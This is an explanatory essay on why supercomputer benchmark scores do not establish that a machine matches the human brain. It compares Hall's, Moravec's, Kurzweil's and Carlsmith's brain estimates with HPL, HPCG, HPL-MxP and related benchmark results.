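# Computer benchmarks and the processing power of the human brain: why a machine's score does not show human equivalence

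## What does it mean to say that a computer matches the human brain?

Human-equivalent processing power is the speed at which a computer would have to calculate to match a human brain. Writers on artificial intelligence have offered figures for it since at least the 1980s, mostly to forecast when machines will be as capable as people. They estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, track the growth of computer speed, and find the date when computers reach the brain's speed. Some writers hold that this date has already passed. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a survey of possible routes to human-level AI, concluded from figures by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that "we have achieved the hardware required to simulate the brain". The same year, the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese supercomputer had run an AI model "as sophisticated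 as a human brain".

The claim that a computer matches the human brain requires a score for the machine, a figure for the brain, and a unit that means the same thing for both. Supercomputer centres publish machine scores twice a year, but the brain figure and the shared unit are harder to find.

### Hall's scale

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave the idea its abbreviation, HEPP, in *Beyond AI* (2007), a book on the future of machine intelligence. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, has published the relevant passage. Because the numbers are so large, Hall works with exponents of ten. A rating of 6 stands for 10^6, or a million, operations per second, and each further point means ten times as many. He rates machines and brains alike:

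| What Hall rates | Exponent | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A person calculating with pencil and paper | −2 | one every 100 seconds |
| ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s | 3.7 | about 5,000 |
| A classic Macintosh | 5.5 | about 300,000 |
| The first stage of image processing in the retina | 9 | 1 billion |
| A top-end PC of 2007 ("Minsky HEPP") | 11 | 100 billion |
| IBM's Deep Blue, at chess only | 12.5 | about 3 trillion |
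| "Moravec HEPP" | 13.5 | about 30 trillion |
| Roadrunner, a supercomputer then still in planning | 15 | 1,000 trillion |
| "Kurzweil HEPP" | 16 | 10,000 trillion |

Hall's own figure for the brain takes one line. He puts the number of neurons at no more than 100 billion, which is an exponent of 11. A neuron makes at most 10,000 connections (exponent 4) and fires at most 100 times per second (exponent 2). To multiply powers of ten one adds their exponents:

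10^11 × 10^4 × 10^2 = 10^(11 + 4 + 2) = 10^17

He then subtracts one point to reach 16, because all three inputs are maxima and the brain does not always run at full capacity. The size of that deduction is a judgement, and he offers no calculation for it.

Hall named the rating of 16 after Kurzweil, who expected that builders of AI would have to copy the brain at roughly the level of its neurons. The roboticist Hans Moravec had instead scaled up from programs that do the work of particular parts of the brain, and had published ratings of 13 and 14, which Hall averaged. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, repeatedly said that existing computers were already fast enough, so Hall gave him the rating of a good PC.

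Hall's scale contains three human equivalents, and the highest is 100,000 times the lowest. The lowest is the speed of an expensive desktop in 2007 and is not based on an estimate of the brain. If Hall had applied the same rule ten years later, his own assumptions about hardware would have given a figure about 300 times larger.

The spread matters less for forecasts. Hall took Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and faster chips, to mean that computers gain 2.5 points per decade at a constant price. An error of a factor of ten then shifts the forecast by four years, and the whole distance from Minsky to Kurzweil shifts it by twenty, which is how Hall arrived at the late 2020s for cheap hardware at the Kurzweil level. That is accurate enough for someone who only needs to be right within a couple of decades. But anyone who says that a particular machine equals a brain today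 has to choose a figure, and in 2007 the figures ranged from the speed of a desktop PC to ten times that of Roadrunner.

Later writers have used much the same range. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 journal article on linking brains to computer networks, puts the brain's "raw computational power" at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. In *A Person of Compute* (2023), the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, used a person as the unit of computing power. He described a desktop computer performing 50 trillion operations per second as "one 400th of a person", which makes one person equal to 2 × 10^16 operations per second.

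### Units of computing speed

Hall's "operations per second" covers more than one kind of operation. An instruction is a basic command to a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Manufacturers used to quote speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and the Macintosh in Hall's list ran at a third of one MIPS. Researchers in scientific computing and AI instead count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, because many instructions do no arithmetic and some modern ones do many FLOPs at once.

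A FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP/s (FLOPs per second) is a speed. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) mentions an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. A computer sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s could do that training in under three hours, and one a thousand times slower could do it in about four months. Estimates of the brain's processing power are nearly always speeds, because a brain has to respond in time to be useful.

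Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that a computer uses to store each number. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers is more exact than arithmetic on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but slower on most hardware, so a speed in FLOP/s means little unless the precision is also given. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough to represent the effect of one neuron's signal on another, while the standard test for supercomputers requires 64.

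That test is High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. The TOP500 list uses it as a benchmark, a fixed test program whose speed on a machine becomes that machine's score, to rank the world's supercomputers. In June 2026 first place went to LineShine, a new computer in Shenzhen. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it ran HPL at 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is a sustained speed, the rate that the machine reached on an actual program. Its peak speed, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, is 2.736 exaflop/s, which TOP500 (2026) calculates from the processors' advertised clock rate. The gap between sustained and peak speed varies a good deal. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, has a higher peak, which TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives as 2.821 exaflop/s,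 but it sustains only 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL. LineShine's score rises to 7.92 exaflop/s on a variant of the test that allows lower precision for part of the work.

It is easy to drop zeros from numbers this large. The usual prefixes, mega (10^6), giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18), go up in steps of a thousand. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world’s fastest for first time* (2026) correctly gave LineShine's speed as more than 2 quintillion calculations per second. The headline of Kovac's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* (2026), in *Scientific American*, gave it as "almost 2 quadrillion", a thousand times too low. Measured against Hall's Kurzweil HEPP, LineShine equals about 220 brains at the correct speed, but only a fifth of one at the speed in the headline.

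### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's side of the comparison starts with a count of neurons, the cells that specialize in signalling. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review from 2024, gives the usual average of 86 billion, with 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a single study of four male brains, from which one can infer only an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found that used the same method on whole brains examined five, all from elderly women, and points to an average between 61 and 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because the distance from 61 to 99 billion is about a fifth of a point on Hall's scale.

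A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the cell's outgoing fibre, the axon, to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage, making that cell more or less likely to fire. Researchers often summarize the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes as the brain learns. Neurons also communicate in other ways, such as through widely diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts, but simple estimates of the brain's processing power leave these out.

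Most estimates that Carlsmith found give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. How often neurons fire is less certain, but Hall's figure of 100 spikes per second looks too high. Some neurons can exceed that rate for a time, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith also cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith adopts an average of 0.1 to 1. Using that range in Hall's sum lowers the total from 17 to between 14 and 15, before any allowance for the brain's idle hours.

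Even with corrected inputs, the unit of comparison remains a problem. A conventional processor runs on a clock, which ticks 1.55 billion times per second in LineShine's case, and takes its commands from a fixed list called the instruction set. An engineer can therefore say exactly what counts as one instruction and how many a program has used. The brain has no central clock of this kind, and nobody has found an instruction set in it. Hall counts each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation. The argument for this is that a computer can reproduce the event with a single addition if all that matters is that it shifts the receiving neuron's potential by the synaptic weight. In one estimate, Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations for the same event, to cover what he took to be more complicated processing in the receiving cell's branches. Both figures depend on a decision about how to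 model a synapse, and the choice between them moves the brain by three points on Hall's scale.

### What "equivalent" could mean

Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" is a clear notion, and compares it to the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question of how many are equivalent to the steel one has no answer until the person asking says what they want to know.

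Carlsmith distinguishes four things that people might want to know about the brain. The first is the computing speed needed to perform the same tasks by any method. The brain is only one example of how to perform them, so studying it does not reveal the minimum, just as studying one bridge does not reveal the fewest bricks a builder could use. The second is the speed needed to perform the tasks in a brain-like way, but someone has to specify how brain-like, and each level of detail gives a different number. The third is the speed needed by a system that engineers could realistically find and train, which depends partly on the state of engineering. The fourth is the brain's own rating, as if it were a computer, an analogy that Carlsmith thinks either reduces to one of the first two readings or raises new problems. Hall's three HEPPs mix these readings. The Kurzweil figure is based on imitating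 the brain at the level of neurons, whereas the Moravec figure is based on the assumption that programmers can find ways to do the same job with less computation.

The claim that a computer matches the brain therefore raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A machine's benchmark score may not show how well it does a different kind of work. When LineShine took first place, experts told Reuters that the result did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). It came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work.

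Even a perfect computer benchmark would not make estimates of the brain's processing power more reliable. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements for running a brain emulation "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation would need.

Even if the two figures were both sound and equal, the machine might not be able to do what a person does. The Chinese model of 2022 was compared with the brain because its 174 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, are similar in number to the brain's synapses. That similarity doesn't show what the model could do. Carlsmith qualifies all his estimates by saying that enough FLOP/s will match human performance only given enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Hall's table already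 shows how much speed and ability can differ. ENIAC could do arithmetic about half a million times faster than a person with a pencil, even though the table gives the human brain a rating of 16.

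## What do computer benchmarks measure, and why do they rank the same machines differently?

A benchmark score is an amount of work divided by the time a machine takes to do it. Benchmarks use very different kinds of work, so the same machine can rank differently on each. In June 2026, Aurora, a supercomputer that Intel built for Argonne National Laboratory, ranked fourth in the world on HPL, sixth on a test that uses sparse data, and second on a test that allows low-precision arithmetic.

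### Instructions per second and the VAX

A rating in MIPS only counts instructions, and processors have different instruction sets, so one processor's instruction can do more work than another's. The VAX, a family of computers that the Digital Equipment Corporation sold from 1977, could fetch two numbers from memory, add them and store the result in a single instruction. Many later processors have simpler instructions and need four for the same job: two to fetch the numbers, one to add them and one to store the result. On this job, such a processor running at 4 MIPS is no faster than a VAX running at 1 MIPS. A machine's MIPS rate also varies from program to program, because a division takes longer than an addition.

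Manufacturers got round this by using one machine as the unit. They sold the VAX-11/780 as a 1-MIPS computer, and any machine that ran a test program ten times as fast was rated at 10 MIPS, however many instructions it executed. The VAX itself executed only about half a million instructions per second. An old MIPS figure may therefore be a multiple of the VAX's speed rather than a count of instructions per second.

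Two small test programs supplied many of these ratings. Harold Curnow and Brian Wichmann wrote Whetstone in the 1970s after collecting statistics on scientific programs. It produces no useful result, but mixes floating-point arithmetic with functions such as sines and logarithms in roughly the proportions those programs used. Its score is measured in instructions of an imaginary computer. Reinhold Weicker's Dhrystone, from 1984, imitates everyday software in the same way, using whole-number arithmetic, comparisons and text copying but no floating-point arithmetic. The VAX-11/780 completed 1,757 rounds of Dhrystone per second, so dividing a machine's score by 1,757 gives its "Dhrystone MIPS". Good floating-point hardware could raise a computer's Whetstone score without raising its Dhrystone score. Both programs also fit into the small, fast memory next to the processor, so neither tests how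 quickly a machine can fetch data from its main memory.

In 1988 a group of manufacturers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to replace such programs with real ones. Its suites have two parts. The 2000 edition had 12 programs that work mainly on whole numbers and 14 that do floating-point arithmetic, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). For each program, SPEC divides the time taken by a reference machine, originally the VAX-11/780 again, by the time taken by the machine being tested. It then combines the ratios with a geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product.

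Suppose that machine A runs one program 100 times as fast as the reference machine and another at the same speed, while machine B runs both 10 times as fast. They get the same score:

√(100 × 1) = √(10 × 10) = 10

Someone who uses only the first program will find A ten times faster than B. The geometric mean has the advantage that the ratio between two machines' scores does not depend on the choice of reference machine, but like any average, it does not show how each machine performs on individual programs.

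The choice of benchmark affects forecasts too. The National Research Council found that SPEC scores grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, or roughly a hundredfold in ten years, and more slowly after that. Hall based his forecast on a gain of about 300 times per decade at constant price. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because these SPEC tests run one stream of instructions and their scores do not reflect price. Still, at the SPEC rate before 2004, machines would take 25 years instead of 20 to get from Hall's Minsky rating to his Kurzweil rating.

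### High-Performance Linpack

HPL solves n equations in n unknowns, in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. Mathematicians call such a system dense. The method is an organized form of the elimination that children learn at school. The program subtracts multiples of one equation from all the others so that one unknown disappears from them, and then repeats this with the next unknown. When m equations are left, each step updates about m² coefficients, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. The total is

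2 × (n² + (n − 1)² + … + 1) ≈ (2/3)n³

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard count, apart from smaller terms that grow with n². The score in FLOP/s is the count divided by the running time. The count for a given n is the same for every machine, whatever operations its hardware actually performs.

The team running the test chooses n, and usually makes it large enough to fill the machine's memory. For LineShine, the TOP500 list's data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives n as 37,647,359. That makes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which took about four and a half hours at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At eight bytes each, the coefficients fill 11.3 million gigabytes. LineShine has about 13 million, going by the 22,680 nodes of 576 gigabytes each that *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulator for the machine, describes.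 (A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.)

Each coefficient takes part in about 25 million operations on average. Arithmetic grows with the cube of n and data only with the square, so a large enough problem always requires many operations on each number. HPL therefore favours machines with many arithmetic units. The rest of the machine affects the score too, but less. Towards the end of a run, when few equations are left, the nodes spend more of their time exchanging data. One Aurora node reached 139 trillion FLOP/s on its own, but in the full run of 9,234 nodes each contributed only about 110 trillion.

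### Sparse data, low precision and graphs

Many scientific programs work on sparse data, in which most of the coefficients are zero and the computer stores only the rest. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG) benchmark is meant to be closer to such programs. It solves equations for a three-dimensional grid. The equation for each point involves only that point and at most 26 neighbours, so it has at most 27 nonzero coefficients. The program starts with a guess and improves it in repeated passes through the data. In a typical step it fetches a coefficient, does one multiplication and one addition with it, then fetches the next one. The score is again in FLOP/s, but it depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between the memory and the arithmetic units.

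Like HPL, HPL-MxP solves a dense system, but it does most of the arithmetic at low precision, which gives a rough solution. The program then calculates at 64 bits how far this solution is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats these steps until the answer is as accurate as one calculated entirely at 64 bits. On Aurora the coefficients take up 16 bits instead of 64, so they need a quarter of the memory, which let Goto and colleagues double n. HPL-MxP favours chips with special hardware for low-precision matrix arithmetic, which manufacturers developed largely for AI. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives this as the main reason the machine gains so little from the lower precision.

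Graph500 measures how fast a machine can search a graph, which is a network of points joined by links called edges. It builds a huge artificial graph, picks a starting point, and finds all its neighbours, then all of theirs, until it has reached every point it can. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit some researchers have also used to rate the brain. The search involves almost no arithmetic and consists of jumps to unpredictable places in memory, often on another of the machine's nodes, so the test favours machines with quick access to memory and a fast network.

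The table compares three machines. The HPL and HPCG scores come from TOP500, and the HPL-MxP scores for LineShine and El Capitan come from IT-Online. Fugaku, a Japanese computer, set its HPL-MxP score in 2020. The June 2026 scores for the leading machines still stand, because the top ten of the November list had no new machines or faster runs (ITPro, *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026).

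| | LineShine | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 64 bits (petaflop/s) | 2,736 | 2,821 | 537 |
| HPL (petaflop/s) | 2,198 | 1,809 | 442 |
| HPCG (petaflop/s) | 22.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| HPL-MxP (petaflop/s, mostly low precision) | 7,920 | 16,700 | 2,000 |
| Graph500 (trillion TEPS) | no known result | no known result | 204 |
| HPL as a share of peak | 80% | 64% | 82% |
| HPCG as a share of HPL | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
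| HPL-MxP divided by HPL | 3.6 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| HPL-MxP divided by HPCG | 360 | 959 | 125 |

LineShine scores about a fifth higher than El Capitan on HPL but only half as high on HPL-MxP. Fugaku ranks ninth on HPL, with a fifth of LineShine's score, but third on HPCG, with nearly three-quarters of LineShine's score on that test. Scores vary much more between tests on a single machine than between these machines on a single test. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is 959 times its HPCG score.

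Fugaku long led Graph500 with 204 trillion TEPS. In November 2025 a commercial cluster overtook it with 410 trillion, according to NVIDIA, which made the cluster's 8,192 chips. The cluster searched a network of 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion links, which takes less than a tenth of a second at that speed. Fugaku's network had four times as many points, so the two machines did not do the same task. Like HPL's FLOP/s, TEPS can count work that a clever program skips, because the score includes every link in the part of the network searched.

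MLPerf, a family of AI benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, does not count operations. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given neural network to a set level of quality. Its inference tests measure how fast a system can use a trained one. For language models the unit is tokens per second, where a token is a word or a piece of one. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, reported more than 200 tokens per second per chip for NVIDIA's GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. That was 2.86 times the speed of the older H200. These are a vendor's claims about its own service. The score also depends closely on the model used, and the same company reported 33,000 tokens per second for its H200 machines on a model with 70 billion parameters. MLPerf replaces its models as the field changes. CoreWeave's 2023 training result was for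 GPT-3, while its results for version 6.0 of the inference tests include the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the models keeps the tests relevant, but it means MLPerf has no long series of scores like HPL's.

### The roofline formula

A simple formula explains why LineShine reaches 80% of its peak speed on HPL and less than 1% on HPCG. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published it in 2009 under the name of the roofline model:

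attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

On a graph, the speed rises in a straight line as a program does more operations per byte, until it reaches the peak and stays flat, like the outline of a roof.

LineShine's processor, the LX2, has a peak of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits and can move 4 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory, according to *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a paper on simulating materials. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a program has to do at least 15 operations for each byte it moves, or about 120 for each 64-bit number, before the arithmetic units limit its speed.

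Most of HPL's work consists of steps like multiplying two dense matrices (tables of numbers). If each matrix has 1,200 rows and 1,200 columns, the multiplication needs 2 × 1,200³, or about 3.5 billion, operations. The two matrices and their product contain 3 × 1,200² numbers of eight bytes each, or about 35 million bytes in total. If each number moves only once, the processor does 100 operations per byte moved. At 4 trillion bytes per second, the memory could supply enough data for 400 trillion FLOP/s. This is far above the processor's peak of 60.3 trillion, so the peak sets the limit.

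In HPCG, a sparse example, one step multiplies a coefficient by a number and adds the result to a running total. The coefficient takes up eight bytes, and its position in the table another four. Two operations for 12 bytes is one-sixth of an operation per byte, even if no other data has to be moved. At 4 trillion bytes per second, the limit is about 0.67 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the peak. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would not raise this limit.

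LineShine has 45,360 of these processors, so the same calculation gives the whole machine a limit of about 30 petaflop/s on this step. Its measured HPCG score is 22 petaflop/s. The estimate ignores traffic between nodes and several other steps of the test, so a closer match would be unlikely. The same reasoning also accounts for Fugaku's high rank. Each of Fugaku's processors has a peak of only about 3.4 trillion FLOP/s but can move about 1 trillion bytes per second, so it needs a little over 3 operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with 15 for LineShine's.

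The formula gives an upper limit and assumes that data arrive in a steady stream. In Graph500, the next address the program needs often depends on the previous piece of data, so the program must wait for that data to arrive, and much of the memory bandwidth can go unused.

### Tuning, peak figures and precision

The National Research Council observed that vendors often optimize their computers for a benchmark before publishing their scores. Some of this is ordinary engineering. For Aurora's HPL runs, engineers from Intel and Argonne adjusted the size of the matrix blocks, used a matrix-multiplication routine tuned for the machine, and chose which network cards would carry each kind of message. They describe the arrangement of the matrix across the nodes as specific to the benchmark, and other choices, such as keeping data close to the chip that uses it, as more widely useful. The machine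 must still solve the equations correctly, so the score is real, but few scientists can put that much work into tuning their own programs.

Other tuning affects little besides the score. Dhrystone copied pieces of text whose length was known in advance and calculated results it never used. A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions, could replace the copying with a few fast instructions and delete the unused work. Weicker released a second version in 1988 to prevent some of this. SPEC had a similar problem with matrix300, a program in its first suite that spent nearly all its time in one short loop. When vendors' compilers began rearranging that loop, the program ran several times faster, and SPEC dropped it from the next suite. In 2024 SPEC invalidated more than 2,000 published results for Intel processors because Intel's compiler used an optimization based on advance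 knowledge of one of the test programs.

Peak speed is calculated without running a test. The National Research Council remarked that it "gives a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". The LX2's peak is its number of cores (independent processing units) multiplied by the clock ticks per second and the operations each core does per tick. With 304 cores and 1.55 billion ticks per second, the figure of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s follows if each core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick, enough to update an 8-by-8 block of numbers. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on simulating charged particles with this processor, reports that the instruction for such blocks is about four times as fast as the one for simple rows of numbers. A program whose work does not fit into blocks can therefore reach at most about a quarter of the advertised peak, and any delay from memory slows it further.

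The largest exaggerations come from mixing precisions. Lux, a new American supercomputer, entered the TOP500 list at number 14 in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits and 40,000 at 4 bits. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives its measured HPL score as 220.79 petaflop/s. At Hall's Kurzweil rating of 10^16 operations per second for the brain, Lux equals 22 brains by its HPL score and 4,000 by its 4-bit figure.

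Data sheets for AI chips add a further factor of two. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at up to 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but this assumes that half the numbers in one of the two matrices being multiplied are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Without such zeros the figure is 1,979 trillion. At 64 bits it is 67 trillion.

A low-precision speed can be a legitimate measure. If Carlsmith's guess of 8 bits for a neuron's signal is right, a machine's 8-bit speed is fairer to compare with a brain than its 64-bit speed. But it is a mistake to compare 4-bit or 8-bit speeds with 64-bit speeds, or with a brain estimate that has no stated precision, as if they all counted the same kind of operation.

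This problem is growing, because much of the newest hardware never gets an HPL score. Only 27 machines were new on the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest since it began in 1993, and Tom's Hardware attributes this to hardware going to AI data centres instead. People usually measure the size of these centres by the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. ITPro puts the two largest known sites at a combined total of about 2.1 million H100 equivalents. Nobody can convert that figure into a TOP500 rank, because chips that match at low precision may differ widely at 64 bits, and because the figure doesn't measure how the sites perform on a real program.

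### What a score predicts

Benchmark makers do not claim to measure computing power in general. They argue, in the National Research Council's account, that testing every computer on one's own programs takes too much time and money, and that a standard suite is useful to buyers if it is close enough to the work they intend to do. The tests serve this purpose well. HPL is a good guide to how a machine will perform on other programs that spend their time on dense matrices, and a run of several hours across a whole machine also shows that the machine is stable. HPCG exists because people who ran sparse programs found HPL a poor guide, and TOP500 now publishes both scores.

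By the same reasoning, a score is informative about brain-like work only if the test resembles that work. If the brain is again assumed to perform 10^16 operations per second, El Capitan equals 1.7 brains on HPCG, 181 on HPL and 1,670 on HPL-MxP. None of these is the machine's true rating. A simulation of individual neurons does only a few operations on each number it fetches, so it is more like HPCG or Graph500. Training a large neural network consists mostly of dense matrix arithmetic at low precision, so it is more like HPL-MxP. Anyone who picks a test is therefore also choosing whether the computer should imitate the brain's cells or do the brain's tasks in its own way.

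People and computers have occasionally taken the same test, as in the economist William Nordhaus's history of computing speed, which starts from arithmetic by hand. The MLPerf benchmark comes closer to what people would call thinking, because its language models answer questions and solve problems. But MLPerf fixes the model and the quality of its output in advance, so a system with twice the score produces answers of the same quality twice as fast.

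## How did Moravec and Kurzweil arrive at their numbers?

Many of the estimates people use for the brain's processing power come from Hans Moravec or Ray Kurzweil. Moravec settled on 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil has published figures from 10^14 to 10^19 calculations per second, and based most of his forecasts on 10^16. George Hotz's "person" of 2 × 10^16 is the figure Kurzweil gave in 1999.

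Moravec and Kurzweil both relied heavily on what Carlsmith calls the functional method. They took a part of the brain whose job a computer program could already do, worked out how much computing the program needed, and scaled that up to the whole brain. Kurzweil also used the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's parts and events and assigns a number of operations to each, as Hall did.

### Moravec's retina estimate

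The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes the image before the rest of the brain receives it. Its light-sensitive cells feed layers of other neurons, which feed about a million ganglion cells, and the fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each fibre as a detector that reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times per second. Robot vision programs did similar work, and he put their cost at about 100 instructions per detection:

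1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS for the retina. He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, and multiplied:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

This works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 times in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons without imitating any individually.

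Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". He also raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred", but kept his estimate for the whole brain at almost 100 million MIPS. At 300 instructions, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS and the brain estimate would triple.

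### Volume or neurons?

Scaling by volume instead of neuron count makes a much larger difference. Moravec's figures were 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, which is only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his published figure.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says his first estimate, in the early 1970s, compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and came to about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. (With the neuron counts he used in 1998, the same method gives 10^12.) For his 1998 book *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14. The two Moravec ratings that Hall averaged, 13 and 14, differ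 mainly because of this change.

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published readers' comments on Moravec's 1998 paper, with his answers. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued that the brain and retina differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But a smaller ratio of brain to retina gives a smaller brain estimate, so by this argument the figure is too large.

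Moravec answered that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same material and energy. It should therefore get as much computation as possible out of each unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. This is reasonable, but it depends on evolution having succeeded about equally well throughout the brain. The cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of its mass. It therefore does most of the brain's computing if the estimate is based on neuron count, but only about a tenth if it is based on volume.

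Comparing by volume also depends on the size of the retina, and Moravec's measurements vary. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain is 30,000 times that size. His ratio of 100,000 would require a retina less than a third as large. In 2000 he counted only the layer that detects edges and motion, a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which gives a ratio of about 40,000 to 50,000.

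Both descriptions understate the size of the retina. It covers nearly three-quarters of the inside of an eyeball about 22 millimetres across, an area of about 11 square centimetres. A layer of that area a tenth of a millimetre thick has a volume of 0.11 cubic centimetres. The brain is about 14,000 times as large, which lowers Moravec's estimate to 1.4 × 10^13. If the layer is the full half-millimetre thick, the estimate falls to about 3 × 10^12. These corrections remove most of the gap between his two methods, leaving a factor of three to fourteen.

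### Is the retina a fair sample?

Scaling by any measure assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the retina. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is highly optimized and very regular, and that it has to be flat. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which may give it significantly more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said that he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought his figure could be too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, which may have happened because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But evolution had more freedom with tissue that does not have to be transparent, so the rest of the brain may compute more intensively than the retina.

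Another reader, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec treated neurons as on/off switches and ignored microtubules, tiny tubes inside the cell that Hughes believed take part in computation. He thought they would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. The physicist Włodzisław Duch replied that he saw no evidence for this. Moravec said it would not matter even if Hughes were right, because his estimate started from what the whole retina does. He argued that whatever happens inside the retina's cells contributes to the edges and movements it detects, so a computer that detects the same edges and movements has matched it.

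The functional method's main advantage is that it avoids the question of how much biological detail to include, but it requires a complete list of what the tissue does. Moravec accepted this condition when he added that his method would hold "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Researchers have since found several such results. In a 2010 review, Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister described retinal circuits that distinguish a moving object from movement of the whole scene, respond ahead of a moving object's position, and signal when an expected flash fails to appear. A program that only detects edges and motion leaves out much of this work, so 100 instructions per fibre may be too few.

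Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to films. Such models can need far more computation than Moravec's detectors. Suppose a model predicts one cell's activity from the last 40 frames of a 50-by-50-pixel patch, or 100,000 values. Multiplying each value by a weight and summing the results takes about 200,000 operations, 2,000 times as many as Moravec allowed. Doing this ten times per second for a million fibres would take 2 × 10^12 operations per second for the retina alone. Multiplying that by Moravec's factor of 100,000 gives 2 × 10^17 for the brain. Real models have several layers, which adds operations, but neighbouring cells can share intermediate results, which reduces them.

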